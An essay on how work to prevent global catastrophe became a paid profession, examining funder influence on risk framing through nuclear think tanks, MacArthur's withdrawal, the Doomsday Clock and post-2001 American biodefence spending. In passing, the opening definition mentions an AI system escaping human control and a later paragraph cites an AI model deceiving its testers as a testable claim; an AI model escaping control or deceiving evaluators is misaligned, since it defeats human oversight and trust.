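# How preventing catastrophe became a profession: careers, funding and the framing of risk

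## What it means for risk work to become a profession

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of serious harm to humanity on a worldwide scale, for example from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Existential risk is the narrower danger of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Writers have imagined such endings for about two centuries, but people have earned a living by trying to prevent them only since roughly the arrival of nuclear weapons. This work has spread fastest since about 2015, as funding for AI safety has grown.

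Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they were worried about the consequences of their work, according to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a short history of existential risk research (Beard and Torres, 2024). A physicist who campaigned unpaid for that cause still had physics as a profession. A graduate who worries about AI in 2026 can apply for a salaried fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI models. Both may be equally sincere, but the physicist could drop the subject or change his mind about it and keep his job, while the graduate may come to depend on work about AI's dangers for rent, colleagues and the next reference.

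### Jobs, schools and licences

Professionalisation is the change by which an activity gains paid posts, training routes, standards and a recognised claim to expertise. In the classic account, *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), the sociologist Harold Wilensky traced the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical path. Later writers usually condense it to a list, as in a study of building workers, *Can Professionalization Alleviate Job Burnout in Construction Workers in China?*: people begin to do the work full time, then set up training schools, then found associations, then obtain laws and rules.

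Wilensky thought that very few occupations would reach the authority of medicine or law. The obstacle that interested him most was the knowledge itself, which can be so vague that laypeople already have it or so narrow that somebody can turn it into a program. Wilensky (1980) explained in *This Week's Citation Classic* that professional authority rests on knowledge between these extremes, part book learning and part judgement that a trainee picks up under supervision. He added that leaders of professional associations kept writing to ask him how to achieve professional status, and that he declined to help.

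Work on catastrophic risk has become a profession only in part. It has full-time jobs and training programmes, but its AI branch is still tiny beside medicine or law, and no law restricts the work to licence holders. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on social workers in the technology industry, traces the changing label for the concern from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, and treats the instability as one sign that these research communities have not yet consolidated as disciplines. "Professionalisation" here therefore means a process that is still under way. Wilensky's data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers also suggested that an orientation towards clients weakens both colleagues' control over one another and professional norms, which is awkward for any field whose clients are few and rich.

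Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, moved the emphasis from stages to rivalry in *The System of Professions* (1988). On his account, professions use abstract knowledge to compete for jurisdiction, the recognised authority to define a problem and treat it. According to a passage in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write an ethics code, but only a body of abstract knowledge lets an occupation redefine its problems and take over new ones, as medicine took over alcoholism and obesity. "Existential risk" looks like an abstraction of this kind. It puts asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI under one heading, which gives people trained in philosophy or forecasting grounds to speak about all of them, in competition with virologists and generals. A reviewer of *The System of Professions*, writing in 2019 from the field of knowledge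 management, concluded that Abbott's theory can predict where a contest will break out but not who will win.

### Movements and expert networks

A social movement recruits people for their convictions and doesn't require special knowledge, but the line between a movement and a profession is not sharp. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture notes, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald described the "professional social movement" in the 1970s. It has paid staff, movement careers and money from grants or from members who send a cheque but never attend a meeting.

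Experts can also form an epistemic community, which the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. Economists in general are a profession, because they share methods and a knowledge base but not a political purpose. The Keynesians among them may be an epistemic community. Interest groups and movements share a purpose but lack an agreed account of causes. Haas also proposed that the groups would behave differently if the evidence turned against their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

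Real groups don't fit these descriptions neatly. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American arms-control experts of the Cold War as an epistemic community and found several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. People who work on existential risk fit parts of all three descriptions, and one person may be both a researcher and a campaigner.

Haas expected the shared beliefs of an epistemic community to offset or outweigh the pressure on its members to give advice that pleases policymakers or helps their own careers. If he was right, salaries need not have much influence on that advice. But he also wrote that these networks give moral support to people with marginal beliefs and inhibit them from recanting later. The ties that protect experts from outside pressure may therefore also make them slower to correct their mistakes. Haas's claim has also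 had little comparative testing, since research on epistemic communities has consisted largely of single case studies, according to *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012).

### Dependence on a funder

The rival expectation comes from organisation theory. Resource dependence is an organisation's need to satisfy whoever controls the money it cannot replace. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, developed the idea, partly from earlier work by the sociologist Richard Emerson, who treated power as dependence seen from the other side. In his notation

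P(A over B) = D(B on A),

that is, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

According to Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, an organisation is more dependent on a supplier when it badly needs the resource, the supplier has more discretion over who gets it, and there are fewer other suppliers. Every organisation needs electricity, but the power company cannot simply refuse to sell it, whereas a foundation can refuse a grant. A small institute that gets most of its budget from one foundation, in a field with few other foundations, is therefore highly dependent even if the foundation never asks it for anything.

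Emerson also described a response to dependence that he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party's values change until doing what the stronger party wants no longer hurts. This can happen without orders or bribes, and the person whose values change may not notice.

Organisations can resist outside pressure. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, list the usual tactics, which range from keeping alternative suppliers, through joining associations and alliances, to giving the source of the pressure a seat on the board. They are more sceptical of the evidence, because much of the early work compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for any single firm. For instance, the data seemed to show competing companies sharing directors, which American law has forbidden since 1914, but the true number was zero. The theory is better at identifying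 where pressure comes from than at measuring how far organisations yield to it.

In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert ran a more direct test on a social movement, comparing newspaper records of civil rights protest with records of grants to civil rights organisations. Protest came before the outside money, according to *Organizational Issues*, so patrons did not create the movement. Funders then favoured moderate organisations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, which "channeled" the movement in a moderate direction. Funding fell after 1973, once disruption had declined. The same notes describe a study of pro-choice groups that fits this pattern, in which professional staff brought formal structures, more stability in bad times and a turn towards institutional tactics.

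This is evidence that patronage steered the movement, though fairly gently. Jenkins and Eckert also found grants to known militant groups that looked like real support, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant agenda. They studied one movement in one country, but if the result applies to catastrophic risk, we would expect patronage to produce more research institutes and policy briefs, and fewer marches.

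### How money and careers reach a description of risk

Above all, patrons can steer risk framing, which is the choice of which danger to name, whom it threatens, what causes it and what would remedy it. The facts alone rarely settle that choice. Beard and Torres mention two early books on environmental collapse, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, which warned of soil erosion, pollution and population growth but were full of racial prejudice and concern for the survival of "the West". The same evidence of erosion could have supported a different account of who was in danger and who was to blame. By contrast, the manifesto on the hydrogen bomb that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955 named the whole human race as the potential victim.

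Money and careers can influence the field's framing of risk through whom the field recruits, what its funders pay for, what its members can say, and what an outside audience will accept.

Recruitment shapes a field's views before anyone has a reason to shade the truth. This is a selection effect, a pattern in a group's views that comes from who joined or stayed. Two ideas have mattered a great deal in recruitment to risk work. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Because future people could vastly outnumber the living, a longtermist may rank a small cut in the chance of extinction above large benefits today. Both ideas helped to expand research on existential risk after 2009, according to Beard and Torres. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman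 told the news agency AFP, in an explainer that The Standard of Hong Kong carried in October 2026, that a movement built on data appeals more easily to people who make decisions that way. A field that hires through effective altruism will probably get more engineers than historians.

Funding can change what an organization works on. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, recounts how the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) put fighting lynching and mob violence at the top of its agenda in the 1920s but was short of money. The Garland Fund offered the largest donation in its history, tied to work on education, and the NAACP shifted its agenda toward education. Francis calls this "movement capture".

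What members of a profession can say depends partly on who might fund them. *Institutional Constraints on the Pursuit of Racial Justice* examines how the NAACP and the United Negro College Fund approached the Rockefeller family, and describes the problem as finding a story that would attract elite donors without challenging the donors' position. Individuals do something similar when they censor themselves, withholding a view for fear of losing money, work or standing even though no one has told them to.

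Audiences outside the field also influence which risk work gets attention. Haas noted that governments sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can later blame the experts if it goes wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "good-story bias", in which readers' taste for dramatic catastrophes crowds out dull ones that are more likely.

Each of these channels can push people to describe risks as larger or smaller. For example, a donor who fears AI may reward alarm, while a company that sells AI may reward reassurance.

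### Why catastrophe is a hard case

Every profession has people who pay for it, and most can also learn from results. Engineers can study bridges that fall down, and weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. But specialists in global catastrophe work on events that have happened rarely or never. Beard and Torres point out that if all the disasters of history were tiny compared with the ones that now threaten, we may learn little from them about how to prevent the larger ones.

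The historical record gives little help in choosing between estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of some global catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without it is about 44% on the first estimate and 92% on the second. Eight decades of survival favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about two, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten. If the catastrophe would leave no survivors, an unbroken record is the only kind anyone could observe.

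Success is just as hard to see, because a prevented catastrophe looks the same as one that was never coming. The *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock, which expresses danger as time to midnight, was set at two minutes in 1953, seventeen in 1991 and 100 seconds in 2020. Nothing since has shown any of those settings to be right or wrong. So funders judge the work by things they can count, such as papers, trainees placed in jobs and meetings with officials, and by the opinion of other people in the field. Haas's test is also hard to apply, since evidence that would make an honest expert withdraw seldom arrives.

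Many of the smaller claims within a catastrophic scenario can be tested, such as whether a laboratory's containment fails, a warning system gives false alarms, or an AI model deceives its testers. Feedback is weakest at the last step, when those findings are used to estimate an overall probability of disaster, which is the number newspapers usually report.

### Who paid and what is true

When someone is paid to make a claim, her testimony is weaker evidence for it, because her salary gives her a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true. The salary doesn't show that the claim is false.

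Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. If an expert with no stake in the claim would assert it 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, hearing her assert it should raise the reader's estimate to about 47%. If her job depends on the claim, and she would assert it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, her assertion should raise the estimate only to about 14%. Her assertion is then much weaker evidence, but it still slightly supports the claim. If she publishes her data and methods, the reader can judge those directly, and her salary matters less.

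Knowing who funded an expert's work may justify checking it more closely, since industry-sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor's product more often than independent trials do. A checker can ask whether the funder could veto publication, whether someone with a different funder reached the same result, and how much of the conclusion rests on the expert's own judgement. Sceptics' work needs the same checks, because they have employers too.

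Checking claims one at a time will still miss the kind of influence that Francis described. The Garland Fund's money did not make the NAACP say anything untrue. Segregated schools were a grave wrong, and the campaign against them led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation. But lynching was still a real danger after it slipped down the agenda. To find this distortion, a reader has to look at the dangers that nobody received money to study.

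## Nuclear weapons: from the atomic scientists to grant-funded experts

The funders of nuclear-weapons experts have changed several times since 1945, while the danger, a large nuclear war, has stayed roughly the same. We can therefore examine whether the experts' questions changed with their funding.

### Who paid, and for which question

No patron funded the scientists' 1945 campaign, so they could ask for very large changes without worrying about whether a donor would renew a grant. They wanted an international body to control atomic energy so that no country could build bombs on its own.

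Bertrand Russell went further and argued that science would bring "appalling suffering" unless the world had a single government with a monopoly of military force, enough economic equality to end envy, a low birth rate everywhere and room for individual initiative (Sundaram, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, 2023). He thought world government had to come first. In 1946 Congress put the American nuclear programme under civilian control, as the scientists had urged, but the American plan for international control stalled at the United Nations.

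Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, started the Pugwash conferences in 1957. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first one, held in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. The conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to talk in private, which favoured questions that an American and a Soviet physicist could discuss as colleagues, such as how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Pugwash also needed both governments to let their scientists travel, so it could hardly organise protests against them. Russell did that through the Committee of 100, which defended civil disobedience. National groups hosted later conferences, and Sundaram notes that they raised money in different ways from country to country. Pugwash could therefore have survived the loss of any single donor.

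Meanwhile the American military began to pay civilians to think about nuclear war full time. The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND at the end of the Second World War under a contract with Douglas Aircraft, and in 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, with the Air Force as its main client. Working for the Air Force led RAND's analysts to study how to deter a Soviet attack rather than how to abolish bombers, but their conclusions could still be unflattering to the client. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues concluded that American bombers on overseas bases were dangerously exposed. They argued that deterrence required forces that could survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. If both sides have such forces, neither gains by striking first, and a crisis is less likely to turn into a war.

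From the 1970s, private foundations, including Ford, the Carnegie Corporation and later MacArthur, paid for much of the research on arms control at universities and think tanks. According to its *Nuclear Challenges* page, MacArthur spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020. Carl Robichaud, who then worked on Carnegie's nuclear grants, described them to Open Philanthropy (2014), a grantmaker studying the field. He said Carnegie paid for policy research, unofficial talks concerning Iran and North Korea, and the training of new experts, but not for direct political advocacy.

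Grants like these favour steps that a government might take within a few years. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) lists the community's successes as the Nuclear Security Summits, the nuclear deal with Iran and New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals. Alexandra Toma, who had worked at a network of donors called the Peace and Security Funders Group, is proud of these results, but they fall far short of what the scientists wanted in 1945.

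Funding can't explain the whole change. The plan for international control failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, before RAND or the foundations had any influence. An expert who gave up on abolition in 1950 may have done so because nobody in power was offering it.

### What donors get from think tanks

Two professors, Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, offered a less innocent explanation. They suggested that institutions get money, political support and "policy relevance" if they support the existing nuclear order, but not if they depart from it. Egeland and Pelopidas, two researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, examined the idea in a December 2022 journal article, "No such thing as a free donation?", and summarized the article in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*.

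Egeland and Pelopidas examined the funding of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security. All 45 acknowledged money from companies that make nuclear arms, from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or from both, though for some these donations made up only a small part of the budget. Money from donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons was tiny by comparison. Egeland and Pelopidas then interviewed think-tank analysts and the grant managers who deal with them.

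Direct censorship was rare. One analyst said a whole project ended after a major funder intervened. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) describes two further cases from the interviews. A former employee said his institute went bankrupt when a government that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons suddenly withdrew its money, which he blamed on the institute's critical work on deterrence. An analyst elsewhere said pressure from a funder had shifted a report's focus from government militarism to terrorists.

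Self-censorship was much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to it (nearly all, according to Responsible Statecraft), and all of them considered it a serious problem for the field. Several feared that a bold proposal, especially for disarmament, would frighten funders away. A grant manager confirmed the risk, saying that a recipient knows it may get nothing next time if it is "very disloyal". Another manager, at a company that helps to produce nuclear weapon systems, said that the company gave money to improve its "brand" and hoped the recipients would think twice before harming its interests. This manager took little interest in the research and would "go elsewhere" for solid analysis.

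Egeland and Pelopidas consider a less visible influence, which they call perspective filtering, more important than either of these. Donors choose which institutes and research agendas to support, and institutes hire people whose views fit. At the Quincy Institute's 2025 panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America*, Pelopidas used the idea to answer a common defence of think tanks, that their analysts believe what they write. He agreed that they do, but a donor still affects the debate when analysts get their jobs because they already hold the donor's view.

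Perspective filtering also makes expert consensus weaker evidence. If ten institutes each hire an analyst who already thinks deterrence is reliable, the analysts' published agreement is mostly a result of whom the institutes chose to hire, and readers learn little from it about whether deterrence works.

The interviews are fairly good evidence that self-censorship happens, because analysts gain nothing by admitting to it and the researchers promised not to name them. Still, people who talk about donor pressure may be those who resent it most, and some interviewees had left their jobs.

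The study is much weaker on how far the money changed what think tanks published. All 45 institutions accept money from interested donors, so there is no comparison group without it. Comparing large recipients with small ones would help, but most think tanks don't disclose the size of each donation. The data also come from a single moment, as Pelopidas pointed out at the panel, so they can't show whether an institute changed its position after a donor began giving. An earlier count of donations, published in Responsible Statecraft (2021), acknowledges that the millions' influence on the work was unknown.

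Political conditions, rather than funding, may explain the narrowness that Egeland and Pelopidas object to. Pelopidas complained that the leading think tanks recommend small adjustments, although the United States and Russia cut their arsenals drastically in the decade after the mid-1980s. But those cuts came at the end of the Cold War. An analyst who proposed small steps in 2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine, may have been guessing what governments would accept, and might have done the same on a university salary.

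Egeland and Pelopidas draw two different conclusions. In the summary, they say they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks, and that their concern is the make-up of the whole community. In the article, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, they urge scholars and journalists to treat any think tank or university programme with large donations from vested interests as a public relations operation. Their evidence is about who gets to speak, so it supports the milder conclusion better. Their own reliance on think tanks' work also counts against treating them as public relations operations.

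Critics of donor influence also have funders. The programme that Pelopidas founded refuses money from weapons makers, the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states and disarmament campaigners, and the European Research Council pays for this work. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for less military intervention. According to the institute's database, the leading American foreign-policy think tanks received $35 million from defence companies over five years, $110 million from foreign governments and $1.5 billion from the American government, mostly the Department of Defense. More than a third of the think tanks disclosed nothing, so the true sums are probably higher.

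At the same panel, Estefanía Terán Valdez of the consultancy On Think Tanks disagreed with Pelopidas, who thought the most important question was whether a donor had a conflict of interest. She thought the form of a grant mattered more than its source. A short project grant ties researchers to someone else's question even if the donor has no stake in the answer, whereas general support lets them pursue their own. Her organisation had surveyed 297 think tanks in 95 countries and found that a fifth of them got at least 80% of their money from one donor. A think tank that followed Pelopidas's advice would refuse money from arms makers and look for a disinterested foundation, but the foundation could later withdraw its funding.

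### MacArthur leaves

The MacArthur Foundation did not sell weapons, and it often gave large, flexible grants that ran for several years. In February 2021 it announced that it would stop funding nuclear work. Toma estimated that its nuclear grants averaged about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, just under a third of the roughly $47 million from all private donors. Other estimates of its share are higher. The Peace and Security Funding Index put it at 54% of $51.9 million in 2018, and the evaluation firm ORS Impact put it at 45% of an $81 million field. The totals differ, presumably because it is hard to decide which grants count as nuclear, but by any of these estimates MacArthur's withdrawal affected much of the field.

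Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, three of the programme's managers, explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that the foundation had reviewed its strategy and "did not see a line of sight" to its ambitious goals within the time it had allowed. MacArthur ran its nuclear programme as one of several "Big Bets", large commitments with a time limit, and ended this one earlier than planned. The managers did not claim that the danger had fallen. A year after the announcement, Russia invaded Ukraine and began to make nuclear threats, so the field was losing its biggest private funder just as its subject became more urgent.

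The foundation spent about $30 million on a final round of grants, which it called the Capstone. Of this, $12.8 million went to keeping ten established organisations going. It spent smaller sums on bringing new people into the field ($5.5 million), on research that challenged deterrence theory ($4.3 million) and on studying the security risks of building more nuclear power stations in response to climate change ($3.1 million).

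A donor leaving the field could still put new questions on the agenda, but it had little time to see them answered. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which drew on interviews with 68 people, found that the researchers had built a more varied network and started new projects. Grantees and experts said, however, that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed. The evaluation also noted that two years was too short for much rigorous research, and that American policy was moving towards a nuclear build-up.

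John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, told its supporters in July 2021 that the discontinued grant had been worth $335,000 a year (Tierney, 2021, *'A big blow'*). It was the centre's largest grant and made up 28% of a yearly budget of about $1.2 million. Among the ten established organisations, nearly half had found some replacement money by 2024, though most still worried about carrying on as before. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of the lack of money and poor working conditions. MacArthur had been paying to recruit women and people of colour, so it was losing part of that investment.

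MacArthur closed several of its Big Bets within a few years. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy that the nuclear field had the hardest time because it had so few other funders (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding*).

When a large donor leaves, a grantee may also find it harder to reassure other funders. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the staff of the Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee, said at the Quincy Institute's panel that foundations require applicants to list their other supporters. Staff and board members took comfort from the list, since another foundation's support suggested that an applicant was sound. An institute that had relied on MacArthur's name would no longer have that reassurance to offer.

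The main new donor was Longview Philanthropy, which advises and makes grants for donors concerned with catastrophic risks. It hired Robichaud from Carnegie to help lead a nuclear programme. Toma expected Longview to give around $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of about $5 million after 2023, and she warned of a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Her estimate depended on Longview keeping to its plan and on no other funder leaving. Within months the FTX Future Fund, another new source of money for work on catastrophic risk, had collapsed. In November 2024 the evaluators still described a field with fewer resources and no replacement on MacArthur's scale. It is unclear how much of the gap new donors had filled by 2026, but the work was still needed, as New START reached its expiry date that February.

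The search for new funders shows in how nuclear experts describe the danger. In a letter that asked readers for money, Tierney named pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons as existential threats and said that only nuclear weapons could destroy mankind in 30 minutes. Toma wrote for prospective donors, with a grant from the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests its money until it can do the most good. She relayed Robichaud's argument that a nuclear war could make other extreme risks worse even if it did not threaten extinction directly. Frightened governments might turn to mass surveillance or rely on AI too hastily, and breaking the nuclear taboo might lead to biological warfare.

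Robichaud's argument may well be right. It also concerns everyone's long-term future, the subject that most interests longtermist donors. MacArthur's programme had concentrated on matters such as relations with Russia and the ability of Congress to deal with nuclear weapons. The same expert could honestly write about either, but the donor's interests help decide which she writes about first.

### The Doomsday Clock

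*MacArthur Foundation Awards $21 Million to 28 Groups*, from Energy Central, lists the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* among the recipients of the final grants. Each January, newspapers around the world report how close to midnight the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock stands, which gives it publicity no think tank can match.

The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for the *Bulletin*'s cover in 1947 and put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good to her. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and from then on its position reflected a judgment about the state of the world. A board of experts now makes that judgment.

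The *Bulletin* defends the clock as a warning to the public and, in words that Beard and Torres quote, "a metaphor, a reminder of the perils we must address". On this view the clock is not a forecast, and critics who ask for the probability behind it misunderstand its purpose. The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a metaphor should need such fine adjustment. The board began to count in seconds in 2020, and by January 2025 it had moved the hand from 90 seconds to midnight to 89. That move made headlines in many countries, although nobody can tell a world at 90 seconds from a world at 89.

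An organisation that depends on attention has a reason to keep moving the clock's hand, and counting in seconds lets it do so many more times before midnight. The *Bulletin* has also moved the hand away from midnight, and it did so by a long way when the Cold War ended. But the hand's position has not always matched the danger at the time. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, the hand stood at seven minutes to midnight. Rabinowitch left it there until the following year, when a treaty banned most nuclear tests, and then moved it back to twelve.

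## American biodefence after the 2001 anthrax letters

MacArthur left the nuclear field while the danger was growing. American specialists in biological weapons, by contrast, saw their field's budget grow to several times its previous size because of a 2001 attack that killed five people. That autumn, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The spores infected 22 people, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of ten years' work at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). NIAID is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, and pays for much of the country's research on microbes.

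### Where the money went

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). The years are fiscal years, which end in September, so 2001 serves as the year before the letters. The 2008 figures are the amounts the president requested.

| Agency | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
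|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 4,035 | 3,704 | 4,148 | 4,090 | 4,044 | 4,182 |
| Defense | 734 | 1,046 | 1,053 | 1,246 | 1,335 | 1,679 | 1,406 | 1,690 |
| Homeland Security | 40 | 85 | 119 | 1,038 | 554 | 523 | 397 | 340 |
| Project BioShield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 885 | 2,469 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 229 | 859 | 397 | 333 | 1,003 | 430 | 375 | 558 |
| Total | 1,327 | 4,970 | 5,604 | 7,206 | 9,509 | 6,722 | 6,222 | 6,770 |

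The 2005 peak in biodefence spending is mostly an accounting effect, because Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs against weapons agents, received several years' money at once. Excluding BioShield, spending rose almost fourfold in a single year and then settled at about five times the 2001 level.

In 2001 the Pentagon spent more than twice as much on biodefence as the health department, but in every later year the health department spent more than twice as much as the Pentagon. NIAID started about 60 large projects between 2002 and 2004, including eight regional research centres, two national high-containment laboratories and nine regional ones. It funded 95 biodefence research grants in 2001 and expected to fund 887 in 2005. Such grants usually cover the wages of students, technicians and young researchers, so the increase also paid for more research staff. State and local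 governments hired too, though *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes their spending as a brief surge.

As the money arrived, officials began to speak of "medical countermeasures", a term that made drugs and vaccines part of security policy, as *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* describes. Meanwhile, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that efforts to stop states and terrorists from getting biological weapons received less than 2% of the total. The Center works on prevention and would like more money for it, but so small a share is hard to explain by the way it counted.

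The label "biodefence" also came to cover work with other purposes. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion of civilian biodefence funding between 2001 and 2014, of which only $13.9 billion went to programmes that had no other purpose. The rest included work such as preparing hospitals for any kind of disaster, so hospital planners who wanted money after 2001 had a good reason to mention bioterrorism.

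### The microbiologists' letter

By 2005 some of the scientists who might have gained from this money were protesting against it. In March, Altman, Bassler and colleagues told the director of the NIH, in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, that the new spending was "a misdirection of NIH priorities and a crisis" for microbiology (quoted in The Daily Princetonian, *Biologists criticize NIH focus*, 2005). Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, and 758 microbiologists signed it.

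The signatories counted 33 NIAID grants mentioning the main bioweapon agents that were awarded between 1996 and 2000, and 497 awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Over the same periods, grants for model microbes (the well-understood species that biologists use to learn how cells work) fell by 41%, and grants for disease-causing microbes outside the weapons list fell by 27%, according to Down To Earth's *Obsessive compulsive funding*.

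NIAID replied within two weeks. Its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) described the biodefence money as "new and additive". The government had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research, and if NIH hadn't received it, another agency would have. NIAID's budget for everything except biodefence rose 52%, from $1,744 million in 2000 to $2,646 million in 2005.

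The officials also found faults in the signatories' figures. The "before" period lasted five years and the "after" period only four years and four months, so a steady programme would have appeared to shrink by 13%. Correcting for this reduces the 41% fall to about 32% and the 27% fall to about 16%. More seriously, the signatories had counted only grants that passed through four of NIH's review panels, but 21 panels were reviewing NIAID's applications in bacterial physiology in 2000, and 30 by 2004. Some of the missing grants may have gone through other panels.

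NIAID's figures do not show that funding for basic microbiology was safe. Its "non-biodefence" budget covers AIDS, malaria and immunology, so the total could grow while work on ordinary bacteria shrank. The officials also counted all grants in bacterial physiology and found that the number rose sharply once the biodefence money arrived. But that count appears to include grants for studying the physiology of anthrax bacteria, the work that the signatories thought was crowding out the rest. Neither side published a count, across every panel, of grants for bacteria with no connection to weapons, which would have settled the matter. The journalist John Dudley Miller compared the two sides' figures and concluded that it was "certainly not a clear picture" (Miller, in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*).

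NIAID had the better evidence on the narrow question of whether NIH took money from other research to pay for biodefence. The number of its non-biodefence grants fell by about 6% between 2003 and 2005, but NIAID blamed rising costs and a flat budget. That explanation is plausible, because the NIH's years of rapid growth had just ended.

A budget table can't refute the charge of distorted priorities. Biodefence went from 2% of NIAID's budget in 2001 to 39% in 2005, and even if every dollar was new, one can still ask whether it bought the most useful research. The signatories also said that investigators and institutions were leaving other work, and NIAID largely accepted this. It said that biodefence had created opportunities for experienced researchers from other fields, who were still adding to knowledge about infectious disease. Congress can appropriate new money within months, but it takes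 years to train a microbiologist, so in the short run the new grants had to draw on people who were already studying something else. The NAACP's move from lynching to education was similar, since its work changed even though the Garland Fund did not take away any money it already had.

The signatories had an interest in the outcome, because they had all received grants from the affected review groups or served on them. But Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 scientists on NIH's own staff joined the criticism, and they did not depend on outside grants in the same way.

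The quarrel probably looked worse than it was because both sides used the same loosely defined labels. NIAID's list of more than 50 priority organisms included influenza, *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis. Biodefence money was already funding research on three diseases that the signatories had listed as important to public health. NIAID reported that research on *Shigella*, a common cause of dysentery, had grown by 560% in four years, largely because of biodefence funds. Researchers could accept biodefence funding and still work on public health, provided that their microbe was on the list.

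### Was the threat exaggerated?

Whether the spending on anthrax and plague was justified depends on how likely a serious attack was. The signatories complained that these diseases cause few deaths, but a potential weapon causes few deaths until someone uses it.

Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued that officials and experts had greatly exaggerated the likelihood of a biological attack. The US Army War College published his study, *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, in December 2005, although it criticised government policy. Leitenberg drew on the historical record, in which fewer states seemed to have offensive biological programmes than in the past and terrorists had mostly failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the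 1990s hurt nobody, and it turned to nerve gas. Al-Qaeda's work in Afghanistan had barely begun. He blamed part of the exaggeration on the institutes, conferences and publicists that had grown up around the subject.

We can learn little about rare, very large attacks from a short list of failures. If ten groups each had a one in ten chance of success, all ten would still fail about a third of the time. Techniques also spread, so a method that Aum's scientists could not master in 1993 may be routine for a graduate student 30 years later. And the anthrax letters were a success of a kind. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

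That last example supports both sides, because it shows that one skilled person could carry out an attack, but the skill came from a biodefence laboratory, and the government built many more of those after 2001. Leitenberg's argument seems strongest as a criticism of confident official statements that a mass-casualty attack was coming soon, and weakest as a forecast for later decades. In 2015, a study by the think tank that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found that specialists still disagreed considerably about how likely a bioterrorist attack was.

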